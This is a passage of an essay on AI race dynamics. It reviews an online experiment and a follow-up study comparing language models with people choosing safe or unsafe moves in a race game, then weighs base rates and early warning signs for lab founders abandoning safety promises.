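Experiments can at least show how ordinary people respond to a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online to play competing companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the other player did. After the fifth round and each later one, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending. When it ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points,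 worth £2.

Unsafe choices put only the winner's earnings at risk. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything, depending on the group. Choosing Unsafe half the time halved that chance.

The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

| Maximum chance of losing everything | People analysed | Average share of Unsafe choices |
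|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60. They found almost no difference, with an absolute Cohen's *d* (the gap between averages in standard deviations) of 0.03. Players in the 10 per cent group, which was added later, chose Unsafe somewhat more often than those in the other two groups, with *d* at 0.34 and 0.32. One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the averages are clear. A separate test of risk appetite did not predict how people played.

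The opponent's last move was a better predictor. When a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. In another model, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

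The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. In one of the two full models, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third if both players had just chosen Safe. In the other model, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was the opposite, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose it again.

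These patterns came from exploratory analysis, and every group faced the same competition, so the experiment can't show that competition itself makes people less safe. It offers some support for reassessment, since players responded to what a rival had just done. It also suggests that people can play riskily without loving risk. It can't test selection among founders, because its players had not chosen to start AI companies. They also didn't have to raise money for chips. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas a catastrophe caused by one lab could kill people who never took part in the race.

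### Language models in the same game

The following month, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with the human players. Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on this study. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 and Claude Opus 5 at 33.

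GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 per cent, but otherwise played little like people. When the researchers grouped similar games, they found eleven common patterns, all of which appeared among the human players. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of these patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's games fitted two. The opponent's last move best predicted how humans and Claude Sonnet 5 played, whereas GPT-5-nano's play depended most on the gap between the players.

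Instructions could even reverse the effect of falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it led. When the researchers described its company's executive as highly tolerant of risk, it chose Unsafe 50 per cent of the time when it was last and 63 per cent when it led.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the effect of a move only 22 per cent of the time. Simulated founders are therefore a poor way to make up for the shortage of real ones.

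### Why five cases are not a base rate

With so few cases, a natural approach is to count them. If all five founders had turned to competition, Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance that the next one will at (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 6/7. The rule adds one to the number who turned and two to the total so that a short run of identical results doesn't produce certainty.

The real count depends on what qualifies.

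| Company | Stated restraint | Dropped to keep up with rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | No military use | Dropped, but Hassabis mainly cited security |
| OpenAI | No need for a financial return | Yes |
| Anthropic | Not pushing the frontier (disputed), and a written promise to pause | Yes, for the written promise |
| xAI | A six-month pause by all labs | Musk was already preparing to compete |
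| SSI | No product before superintelligence | Not by November 2025 |

If only OpenAI and Anthropic count as having turned to competition, that is two cases out of five, and the next founder's chance of doing the same is 3/7, or 43 per cent, by Laplace's rule. If DeepMind and xAI also count, the chance rises to 5/7, or 71 per cent.

A bigger problem is that these five are on the list because they built AI companies, so the count leaves out everyone who had similar fears and didn't build one. Adding 15 such people, none of whom had turned to competition, would lower the estimate from 6/7 to 6/22, or 27 per cent. Nobody knows the true number, since people who decide against founding a lab rarely announce it. The count may also leave out labs that stayed small because they kept their promises.

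A rival negotiating with someone who already runs a frontier lab should use the figure for people who built one. Anyone asking whether concern for safety usually gives way to ambition needs the figure that also includes those who stayed out. Neither figure is much evidence about a founder who has left and promised not to return, because none of the five has done that.

The cases are also far from independent. Musk invested in DeepMind, co-founded OpenAI and then founded xAI. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and SSI, and Amodei worked at OpenAI before Anthropic. Each new lab was partly a response to an earlier one. If the five amount to a single case, Laplace's rule gives 2/3 instead of 6/7, and one case can hardly establish a base rate.

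### When a change of mind should count

A founder who abandons restraint may say they were responding to new evidence rather than to competition. This makes little difference to a rival trying to predict what the founder will do, because the restraint is gone either way. It matters more to anyone judging the founder's honesty, who would need to know whether the evidence was in fact new.

OpenAI seems not to have foreseen how much computing would cost. At its launch, it expected that over the next few years it would spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion its backers had pledged. Little more than a year later, it wanted billions. The progress of rivals is a weaker excuse, because Altman assumed from the start that somebody else would build AI and had little reason to be surprised when others tried.

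Honest changes of mind should also be hard to predict. Suppose a founder thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that joining the race is justified. New evidence might move that figure to 80 or to 20, but if 50 was a fair estimate, the possible later figures must average 50, or the founder should have started from a different number. If five founders each independently had an even chance of moving in either direction, all five would move towards racing only one time in 32. If all five did, that would suggest they were ignoring something they could have foreseen.

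One shared surprise, such as the success of ChatGPT, could have pushed several founders toward competition at once. Founders have also sometimes decided the other way, as when OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training in 2026.

Turner thinks that someone who signed the 2018 weapons pledge and works at Google has three honest options: explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer hold it, or quit. In his interview with Perrigo, Hassabis comes closest to the first, but he mostly recasts a ban as a weighing of benefits and harms. He has since asked for a standards body within the US government to oversee frontier labs. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* compares that request with the condition he attached to the 2014 sale and calls the outcome "a cautionary tale". A founder could make a later change of mind easier to believe by writing down, when making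 the promise, what evidence would justify dropping it.

### Signs visible in advance

Some warning signs are public from the first day. One is a gap between the cost of what the founder plans to build and the money available without customers or a large corporate partner. OpenAI's gap became large only in 2017, so outsiders would have had to keep checking. If a lab were founded now, the gap would be obvious at once, because the rough cost of frontier training is widely known.

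The promise itself can be another sign. DeepMind's was specific, but Google owned the company, and no outsider had the power to hold Google to the terms. Anthropic's supposed promise about the frontier was weaker, since it was apparently oral and nobody had defined "the frontier". SSI's is easy to check because it depends only on whether the company has released a product.

A founder's reasons for starting also help predict a turn to competition. Someone who says that a particular rival must not win the race has a reason to speed up whenever that rival does. Company registrations, large chip orders and job advertisements can show whether a founder who calls for a pause is also preparing to race. The registration for Musk's company was on file in Nevada before the pause letter appeared, although the press did not report it until April.

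Early conduct may help slightly in predicting the turn to competition. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, people who chose Unsafe in the first round had about 1.2 times the odds of choosing it later, a weak and only marginally significant link. For a lab, the nearest equivalent to that first choice might be its response to the first rival product that embarrasses it.

Nobody has tested any of these signs on founders who kept their word, so nobody knows how often they give false alarms. Nearly every ambitious technology company needs more money than it has and names a competitor it wants to beat. The most revealing evidence about OpenAI, Altman's May 2015 email to Musk about beating Google, became public only nine years later, because Musk had sued.
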